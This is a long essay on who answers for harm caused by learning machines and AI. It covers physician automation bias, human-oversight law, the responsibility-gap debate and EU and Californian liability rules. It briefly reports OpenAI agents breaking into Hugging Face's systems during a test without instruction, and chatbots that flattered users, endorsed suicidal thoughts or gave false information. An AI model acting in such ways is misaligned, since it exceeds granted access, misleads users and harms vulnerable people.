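A doctor who approves everything leaves the machine's accuracy unchanged. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

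Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

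These physicians followed bad advice, whereas those in Wu and colleagues' trial often left out good advice. Telling doctors to trust AI more would lead them to leave out good advice less often but follow bad advice more often. They need to know when the advice is good, and Wu and colleagues note that models cannot reliably indicate their own uncertainty.

Review also takes time, and delay can cause harm. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of their cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 per cent for following a model's advice. These figures come from experts' ratings, not from injuries to patients. Still, where people wait months for a specialist, requiring one to approve every recommendation could cause more harm than it prevents.

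### Responsibility without control

Suppose a doctor's review makes diagnosis slower and no more accurate, but the hospital still holds her responsible for every result. Her signature then does nothing for the patients and mainly lets the hospital and the machine's maker blame her when the machine is wrong. Wiener's gadget worshiper uses a machine to avoid responsibility for his decisions, and the people who chose this machine use the doctor in the same way.

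Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis, that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In one example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as probably cancer. The patient may undergo unnecessary treatment if she accepts the result, but if she overrules it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable if the tool was right.

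Wiener wanted the doctor to stay because he wanted feedback to pass through people, who could turn back before it was too late. That requires enough information and a real power to refuse, so his reasons don't support giving her only thirty seconds for each scan. A hospital that does this has decided that she will approve most results without checking them, and it should answer for most of the errors that follow. She would still be responsible for an error she noticed and let pass.

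A hospital that lets a machine diagnose patients without a doctor is still responsible for the diagnoses, because it chose to use the machine this way. It can explain how it tested the machine, how it watches for mistakes, and what would make it stop using the machine. Wiener's demand that people keep revising their goals applies to the hospital even if no doctor reviews each case.

### Oversight in law and nuclear command

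Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these ideas into duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The article, as quoted by activeMind.legal, requires that the people in charge can override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

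The stop button combines Wiener's handle with his failsafe pump. Like the pump, it works only if somebody knows which state is safe. Awareness may not protect people much either, since the planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had learned to evaluate AI critically.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. Leaseurope, a trade association, says the new date for high-risk systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028.

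Some governments have also promised to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements that no treaty or inspections back up.

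Human control would mean little if a president had only minutes to decide and no way to check a machine's warning. He would be in much the same position as the doctor with thirty seconds for each scan. Wiener saw a further difficulty, because he thought most useful learning machines would need a human expert as arbiter, and atomic warfare has no experts. A president may have the power to overrule the machine, but neither he nor his advisers have experience of such a war to help them judge when they should.

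## The dispute since the 1990s over who answers for a learning machine

Wiener's gadget worshiper uses a machine to escape blame. Since the 1990s, philosophers have asked whether a machine can cause harm that no one is to blame for, even when nobody is trying to escape blame. This might happen because too many people contributed to the harm, or because none of them could have known what the machine would do.

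### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published "Accountability in a Computerized Society". She took her idea of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. Nissenbaum called people accountable when they step forward to answer for such a harm. Accountability differs from liability, since an insurer can pay for an accident without anyone explaining how it happened.

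Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward in a society that depended on computers, sometimes out of genuine puzzlement and sometimes on purpose. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, goes back over the four barriers she had described:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
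- Bugs: developers treat software errors as unavoidable, so a careless mistake doesn't look like anyone's fault.
- Blaming the computer: people talk as if the machine had done wrong and stop looking for the person who should answer.
- Ownership without liability: companies own the software they sell but refuse responsibility for it, often in terms that customers accept with a click.

Thirty years earlier, Wiener had described how people blame the computer and how its reputation for objectivity makes the excuse work. Blog of the APA (2023) criticizes the same reputation today. Sellers promise that automated decisions will be free of human prejudice, but the systems often learn from the past decisions of prejudiced people.

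Each time Wiener told the story of "The Monkey's Paw", he came close to the problem of ownership without liability but passed over it. In the story, the company pays the parents but accepts no responsibility. He also had little interest in bugs. His bottle factory and his war machine do exactly what they are programmed to do, and the fault lies in the purpose. He therefore had no answer to a developer who says that all software contains errors.

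Wiener's most serious omission is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. He counted armies and corporations as machines with human parts, but he worried about what they do to people. When he wrote about blame, he usually pictured one man handing his responsibility to one machine.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, shows what this picture leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the machine gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, and people had exaggerated the machine's reliability. It also displayed so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that one operator had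 learned to ignore them and did not notice when it was set to overdose a patient. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

It doesn't follow that nobody was to blame. Suppose an overdose happens only if five groups all fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. The chance of an overdose is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Each group can truthfully say that its mistake would have harmed nobody without the other four mistakes. But any group could have halved the risk by halving its own rate of failure. Blame is not a fixed quantity divided among the groups, so a sixth careless group would not reduce the blame on the other five.

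### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who deserve blame. Andreas Matthias, who had worked as a programmer before he turned to the ethics of robots, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some harms nobody deserves blame.

He begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. An operator who then starts the machine accepts responsibility for it. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

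Sometimes neither the maker nor the operator has control of the machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sensible and that he carried it out correctly, because the decision depended on experience the vehicle had gained on Mars.

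Matthias argues that the maker loses more control with each advance in programming. In a system of written rules, the programmer can find a bad rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If it also learns while in use, it has to try things out, and some of its errors are a necessary part of learning. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. The maker has changed from a coder into a creator of "software organisms", and much of his control has passed to the machine's surroundings, including its users.

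Matthias also thinks people will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the same tasks. He concludes that society must either blame people unjustly or accept a responsibility gap until it finds a new way to deal with these cases in morals and law.

Matthias shares Wiener's premise that the maker of a learning machine cannot work out its later behaviour from its original program. Wiener inferred that whoever hands the machine a decision keeps full responsibility for it, while Matthias inferred that nobody can be responsible for some of the machine's decisions. They disagree because Matthias looks for control at the moment when the vehicle turns towards the hole, whereas Wiener would look for it at the moment when somebody decided to let the vehicle steer.

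Matthias knew of this reply. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". He adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He is right that being at fault for selling the lift is different from being at fault for each of its movements. But most blame for accidents is blame for an earlier decision. We blame a drunk driver for getting into the car, even if he can no longer control it by the time he hits someone.

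Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because a good average performance does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That sets too high a standard. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame because he knows the risk is high.

Two of Matthias's other examples have this problem. In one, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures them. The makers could not have predicted that collision, but they could have limited the speed of a toy that changes its own way of walking in homes with small children. In the other, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer sometimes finds cancer in healthy people because its programmer chose that error as the less dangerous one. He foresaw the harm and had a good reason for accepting it, so he is responsible for the choice, though it was defensible.

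In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias added that people cannot supervise such machines because the machines have better senses, faster processing and perfect memory. Wiener had made the point about speed in 1960. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution and that there was now a wider crisis of responsibility.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

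The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers could neither control nor predict the choice, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices depend on their programming. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot be punished in any way that would matter to it.

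Sparrow concludes that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong. Matthias had thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow wants armies to give up this kind.

Sparrow's conclusion creates a difficulty for his argument. If it is wrong to send out a weapon for which nobody can answer, an officer who knowingly does so can be blamed for it. Sparrow could reply that blame for launching the aircraft is not the same as blame for killing these particular soldiers, and that the laws of war demand somebody who answers for the killing. The reply has some force, because an officer whose aircraft happened to kill nobody would have done the same wrong. But it makes his argument depend on a special rule about killing in war, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to a lift or a diagnostic machine.

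### Whether the gap exists

Deborah Johnson, who taught the ethics of technology at the University of Virginia, thinks that Matthias and Sparrow misunderstand how people develop machines. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argues that computers remain products of human decisions and institutions, however independently they behave. In her view, a computer is not a moral agent, because it has no freely formed intention to act. It still matters morally, since its designer gave it a purpose and built it to have certain effects. When someone acts with a computer, Johnson wants people to judge the designer, the computer and the user together.

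Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, adds that a responsibility gap can open only if people wrongly decide both to put into service a machine that nobody understands or controls and to agree that nobody will answer for it. The first decision doesn't commit them to the second. No law of technical progress forces either one, because investors, regulators, engineers and the public all influence what gets built. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap will make people comfortable with one.

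Johnson's reply shows that a society can always name somebody to answer for a machine, but not that the choice would be fair, which was Matthias's question. A town could agree in advance that its mayor will answer for every lightning strike. He would then have to explain and apologize, but he would not be to blame. Johnson's best practical reason for keeping people responsible is that it presses developers to make their machines safe. She admits that a responsibility gap may occur if people choose badly.

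Other critics reject the principle that responsibility requires control. Johnson reports that Matteo Santoro and colleagues pointed to other settings in which people assign responsibility without requiring control. Her own example is strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault. Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argued that engineers take on responsibility for dangerous products as part of their profession, whether or not they can control them. Strict liability resolves Matthias's problem for compensation but not for blame, because a company can owe money for a harm that it did everything to prevent. Professional duty is a better answer, since an engineer who releases a machine has accepted a risk on behalf of other people.

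Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp developed this idea in "The Risks of Autonomous Machines" (2023). They argue that no harm done by such a machine leaves a responsibility gap. If the makers, or the regulators who let the machine into service, accepted too high a risk, they were reckless and are indirectly to blame. If the risk was acceptable, the harm was bad luck and there is no blame to assign.

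The acceptable level of risk depends partly on what the profession has already learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. Such programs were new then, and the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept his excuse today. By the same reasoning, the first company whose model fails in some new way may be blameless, but a company that has read about the failure and repeats it is to blame.

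In "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers four things that people can lose separately. The first is culpability, which is missing if nobody deserves blame. Second, people may become unable to explain their own decisions to one another, as when a manager cannot tell an employee why she was dismissed. Third, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public office. Fourth, engineers may not know, or may not care, that preventing certain harms is part of their job.

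This division is useful because the remedies differ. If a welfare office follows a machine's advice and refuses a woman's claim, punishing a programmer won't tell her why. The office can owe her a reason even if nobody made a mistake. If Matthias's argument succeeds, it establishes only the gap in culpability.

### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases in which the wrong person gets the blame. She called the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot switched itself off and left the crew to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings.

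The doctor who has to sign a machine's diagnoses without time to check them is in the same position. Matthias would excuse her because she lacks control, and Elish explains why she may get the blame anyway. She is the person nearest to the harm, and her name is on the form. An article on AIhub adds that operators do a good deal of unnoticed work to prevent failures, and that other people then credit the machine for the reliability. A hospital that relied on this apparent reliability might remove the doctors who had been correcting the machine's mistakes.

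Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that two other warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly but did not object, because their captains assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its sophisticated Aegis defence system, had better information. These officers already had the right answer, unlike a doctor with no time to look.

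### Dropping the question

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018; later version with Tae Wan Kim), John Hooker thinks it is a waste of time to ask whether the machine or its designer is responsible. He calls a being autonomous if people can explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives as well as by physical causes. A household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that water would worsen the rust in its joints. If it could regularly give such coherent reasons, its owner could treat it as an agent, even if she could predict everything it did from its program.

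Hooker believes that physical and social causes determine the behaviour of people as well as machines, so he doubts that anybody is responsible in more than a weak sense. He thinks that people who want to hold somebody responsible really want to encourage good behaviour, and that they should ask which rules would do that. Making designers liable for harm even when they took every available precaution may sometimes help, because the price then includes the cost of accidents.

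Suppose a machine injures one customer in 10,000 and each injury costs £50,000. A maker who has to pay will add £5 to the price. A £2 safety device that halved the number of injuries would save him £2.50 per machine, so he has a reason to fit it. A maker who doesn't have to pay saves £2 by leaving it out. Liability of this kind would also give Wiener's gadget worshiper less reason to stay ignorant of the danger, since he would pay whether or not he had known about it.

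The proposal is sensible as policy but leaves out part of what people want. A mother whose child is injured may want the company to admit that it ignored a warning, and a payment it would have made anyway doesn't give her that. Incentives are also a poor guide to who deserves punishment, because punishing a blameless engineer might make the others more careful. Hooker insists on respecting people's autonomy, which may rule out such punishment, but then he needs a way to distinguish engineers who did wrong from those who didn't.

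### AI agents

The dispute began with machines that hardly anyone had used, but it now concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and are usually built on language models. Matthias had described software agents that act out of their creator's sight, so that the creator may not hear of a fault until much later. In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the company Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They therefore recommended against developing fully autonomous agents, the option Matthias had ruled out as unrealistic.

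OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems during a test in July 2026. Nobody had told them to, so on Matthias's reasoning the attack might look like a responsibility gap, but OpenAI had chosen the test, the number of agents and the limits on what they could reach. The agents add to Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because hundreds of them can contribute to a harm and none can answer for it. The people who could answer for this attack had all worked on the test or decided how to run it, so it was easier to identify which company should explain it than it would be with a product that passes through several firms.

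Users can also cause harm through an agent. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the people who set a goal of profit could not have predicted each false report. But if someone chose a vague instruction because it left out the details, their lack of control over those details is a poor excuse.

Language models also fit one part of Matthias's argument badly. He was most concerned about machines that keep learning in use, whereas most language models keep the same weights from one release to the next. The notes an agent saves and the documents it reads can still change what it does. But a maker who tests a fixed model before release knows more about it than the maker of Matthias's Mars vehicle could have known about the vehicle.

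### One case, several answers

An invented case that does involve continued learning makes it easier to compare the positions. A maker sells a model that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. A housing company deploys it, and a caretaker works through its list every morning. The model keeps learning from records of which requests turned out to need a repair. At first it treats reports of headaches and stuffy rooms as urgent. By its second winter it has learned that nearly all of them are resolved by opening a window, and it puts them last. One of these reports comes from a flat where a boiler's flue is blocked. Carbon monoxide seeps into the flat above and permanently injures a neighbour who has never used the system.

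No tester had seen the model do this. The maker had tested it on 20,000 requests before release and found no dangerous mistake, but a test of that size can miss rare ones. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes was p, the chance of seeing none was (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 20,000. At that rate, a company with 100,000 requests a year could expect 15 dangerous mistakes. This estimate applies only to the model as it was when tested, and assumes that the test requests resembled real ones.

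Applied to this case, the positions make the following demands. Sparrow is missing because his argument concerns killing in war.

| Position | Maker | Deployer | User (the caretaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Fix some rules that learning cannot change | Answer for handing over the sorting | Watch the results and step in |
| Nissenbaum | Don't excuse the mistake as a bug | Say who will answer to the neighbour | Don't blame the model |
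| Matthias | Warn of known dangers, but take no blame for this mistake | Follow the manual, but take no blame | Take no blame |
| Johnson | Design the model so that people can control it | Settle in advance who answers for what | Answer for her own part |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Keep the risk acceptably low | Refuse a model that is too risky | Take no needless risks |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Be able to explain the change | Explain it to the neighbour | Know which dangers are hers to prevent |
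| Elish | Give her real control | Don't use her as a shield | Answer only for what she could have noticed |
| Hooker | Pay, if that will make models safer | Pay, if that will improve its checks | Respond to sensible incentives |

The caretaker's share of the blame depends on her working conditions. If she has ten minutes to approve 200 requests, she has three seconds for each, and Elish is right that the company should not use her to avoid blame. If she read the tenant's message, suspected gas and left it for the next day because the model had ranked it last, she is partly to blame.

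The maker and the company could have done a good deal without predicting this accident. Both knew that the model would change, and they could easily have added a rule that sends any request mentioning headaches in a room with a boiler to a gas engineer. The company could also have checked the requests at the bottom of the list. If one in 1,000 of them was dangerous, a monthly check of 500 would have had a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 3,000 a 95 per cent chance. If they did none of this, there is no responsibility gap, because they were careless, and their helplessness on the day of the accident, which Matthias describes, doesn't excuse them.

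Suppose instead that they took every precaution an expert would have recommended. They fixed the rules for gas and checked a large sample every month, but a tenant's unusual wording still led to a mistake between two checks. Matthias, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would all say that nobody can justly be blamed, and would disagree only about whether this leaves a gap in responsibility. I think the critics have the stronger case, because people already accept that a well-tested drug can injure a patient through nobody's fault.

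Even so, the maker and the company owe the neighbour an explanation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between someone who has to explain and a forum that can question and judge him. Nissenbaum and her colleagues note that the person who explains need not have caused the harm, and may instead be the one best able to explain it or pay for it. The maker can find out how the model's ranking changed, and the company can say why it trusted the model and what it will do differently. Both should do so even if neither was at fault. The neighbour's case is hardest if the maker kept no record of what the model learned, but then the maker is at fault for a careless choice.

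### What Wiener anticipated and whom he influenced

The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum has long argued that Wiener founded computer ethics in the 1940s and early 1950s, before Walter Maner named the subject in the mid-1970s. Bynum relies mainly on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where Wiener discussed how computers would affect work, justice and human purposes. The claim is fair if a founder is someone who treats a subject early and broadly, but much weaker if a founder is someone whose work others build on, since Bynum himself wrote that people had virtually ignored Wiener's contribution for decades.

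The later papers on responsibility support that second judgement. None of Nissenbaum's 1996 article, Matthias's 2004 paper, Johnson's 2014 article and Hooker's 2018 paper lists Wiener or *God and Golem, Inc.* in its references. The nearest thing to an indirect link is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He took up Wiener's warning about machines that people understand too late in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and Nissenbaum cites his 1972 article on the computer and society.

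Authors can absorb an idea without knowing where it came from, so we cannot conclude from four reference lists that Wiener had no influence. But these authors had other sources for their main ideas. Nissenbaum took her account of blame from Feinberg, and the phrase "many hands" comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. Matthias took his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

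## Legal liability for the makers of learning machines

Under product liability, a court can order a company to pay for an injury caused by its defective product without deciding that anyone deserves blame. The older law of fault requires a finding that somebody was careless.

### Fault and defect

Under fault liability, an injured person has to prove carelessness. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of a bill on AI. Under product liability, she has to prove that a defect in the product caused her injury. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a law firm's guide to European law, explains that she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

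Suppose a kettle's handle snaps and a customer scalds herself. To prove the manufacturer was at fault, she would have to find out what went wrong at the factory, such as a skipped inspection. But she can point to the broken handle to prove a defect, and the manufacturer may then have to pay even if it inspected every kettle carefully.

Both kinds of law traditionally look at the time of sale. A judge asks whether the maker took enough care before selling the product, or whether the product was safe when it left the factory. This works for products like kettles, which wear out but don't learn. A learning machine may be safe when the maker sells it and dangerous a year later. The maker can then argue that it took enough care before the sale, and that the defect did not yet exist. The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products allowed the second defence, and lawyers disagreed about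 whether software was a product.

### What the new European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", and law firms often still give that date. Because the old directive covers only products that reach the market before 9 December, neither law would have covered products that first reached it on that day. A correction in May 2026 removed the gap.

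Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this applies however a company supplies the software, including as a cloud service, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. People who suffer injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data can claim even if they never used the product, but companies cannot.

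Article 7 calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One factor courts must consider is how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Wiener's view of the maker's responsibility leads to much the same conclusion.

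The maker's liability also lasts longer. Manufacturers can still escape liability if a defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a company that can change its model remotely can't treat the sale as the end of its duties. But a newer, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

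These rules would help the neighbour in the invented case of the repair requests, who was injured by carbon monoxide after a model learned to put reports of headaches last. If the maker could still update the model, it could not excuse itself by saying that the model had learned the bad ranking after the sale. A maker that had given up all control could try that defence, but the neighbour could reply that the model was already defective when it was sold, because it could learn to stop treating a gas leak as urgent.

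The directive mainly covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. The housing company that deployed the model would count as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the model outside the original maker's control and then supplied it or put it into service. Otherwise the neighbour would have to sue the housing company under national law and usually prove fault. If several companies are liable under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This deals with much of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands as far as compensation is concerned.

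### Evidence and the undiscoverable defect

An injured person can rarely prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Once she has made her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
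- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The neighbour could ask for the model's logs and the records it learned from. The maker's duty to disclose covers only evidence it has, so if the maker had kept neither, a court would have to decide whether it had failed to disclose evidence. The neighbour could still argue that the lack of records made her case excessively difficult to prove.

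The maker's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. Article 11 judges this by the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the maker controlled the product, not by what this maker knew. A company can't use the defence merely because it never read the published experiments on specification gaming. It also doesn't have to foresee the exact accident. The neighbour could argue that the defect was discoverable because a large monthly check of low-ranked requests would probably have exposed the mistake.

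This defence preserves a small part of Matthias's responsibility gap in compensation law. If no available test could have revealed the danger, the injured person may get nothing under the directive. Article 18 lets countries remove the defence. They may keep existing rules that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new ones for particular categories of product when the public interest justifies it. An injury from an undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not another.

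EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until a country has put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day notes that a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

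### The withdrawn proposal

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove, by letting courts order disclosure and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to an AI system's output. It would also have helped people sue deployers as well as makers, and for kinds of harm that the product directive leaves out. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider effort to reduce regulation.

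ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the product directive doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent. If an agent buys the wrong shares, its owner must rely on her contract or on national fault law. So must someone who loses a job because of a faulty automated assessment but suffers no medically recognised harm.

In October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to try again to introduce AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak also wanted a new law to cover testing and development. The centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.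 But an injured person needs compensation, and the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies. Some of those duties, including human oversight under Article 14, do not yet apply.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has dealt with a narrower question, whether a company can defend itself by blaming the AI. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

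Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as systems of varying autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs. That definition is nearly as broad as Wiener's definition of a machine. The bar covers makers, deployers and users.

The law doesn't by itself make any of them liable. A plaintiff must still prove a claim under some other rule, such as the one on ordinary care. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and they may show that another person was partly at fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis for the state senate, notes that amendments of September 2025 clarified how the bill affected defences and evidence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

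If Matthias's vehicle had run somebody over in California, its programmer could not defend himself by saying that the vehicle chose its own route. He could still argue that no competent programmer would have foreseen the accident, and he would support this with much the same evidence about how the vehicle learned. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to the barred defence that the vehicle acted on its own.

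AB 316 fits Wiener's view that a machine cannot take over a person's responsibility, but his demand for "full responsibility" is much stricter because he made no exception for reasonable precautions. A California court might not hold a user liable for following a machine's advice if the user had taken every reasonable precaution.

### From an airline ticket to mass shootings

Air Canada came close to this defence in a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The airline later refused to pay because its policy, stated correctly on another page of its website, did not allow this.

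British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a deployer can be liable under ordinary fault law. The EU's product directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

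The leading American cases concern deaths, and most are against makers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed the claims about the design of the company's chatbot app, but not those about the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

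Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, accused the company of selling a defective product and failing to warn them of known dangers. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they claimed in part that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denied causing the death. It blamed Adam's improper use of the chatbot and said he had broken its terms of service, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

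In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including the Raines' suit. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They direct these claims at GPT-4o, the model whose excessive flattery OpenAI had to correct in 2025. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

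Other suits concern killings by ChatGPT users. Relatives of the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, say OpenAI should have warned the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company had closed the killer's first account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs say two employees had found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

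| Suits against OpenAI | Court | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides and psychological harm, including the Raines' suit | San Francisco Superior Court | 33 suits coordinated |
| Suzanne Adams, killed by her son after he had consulted ChatGPT | Federal court | Allowed to go ahead in April |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Federal court in California | OpenAI sought dismissal of 41 suits in November; hearing on where to try them set for 17 December |
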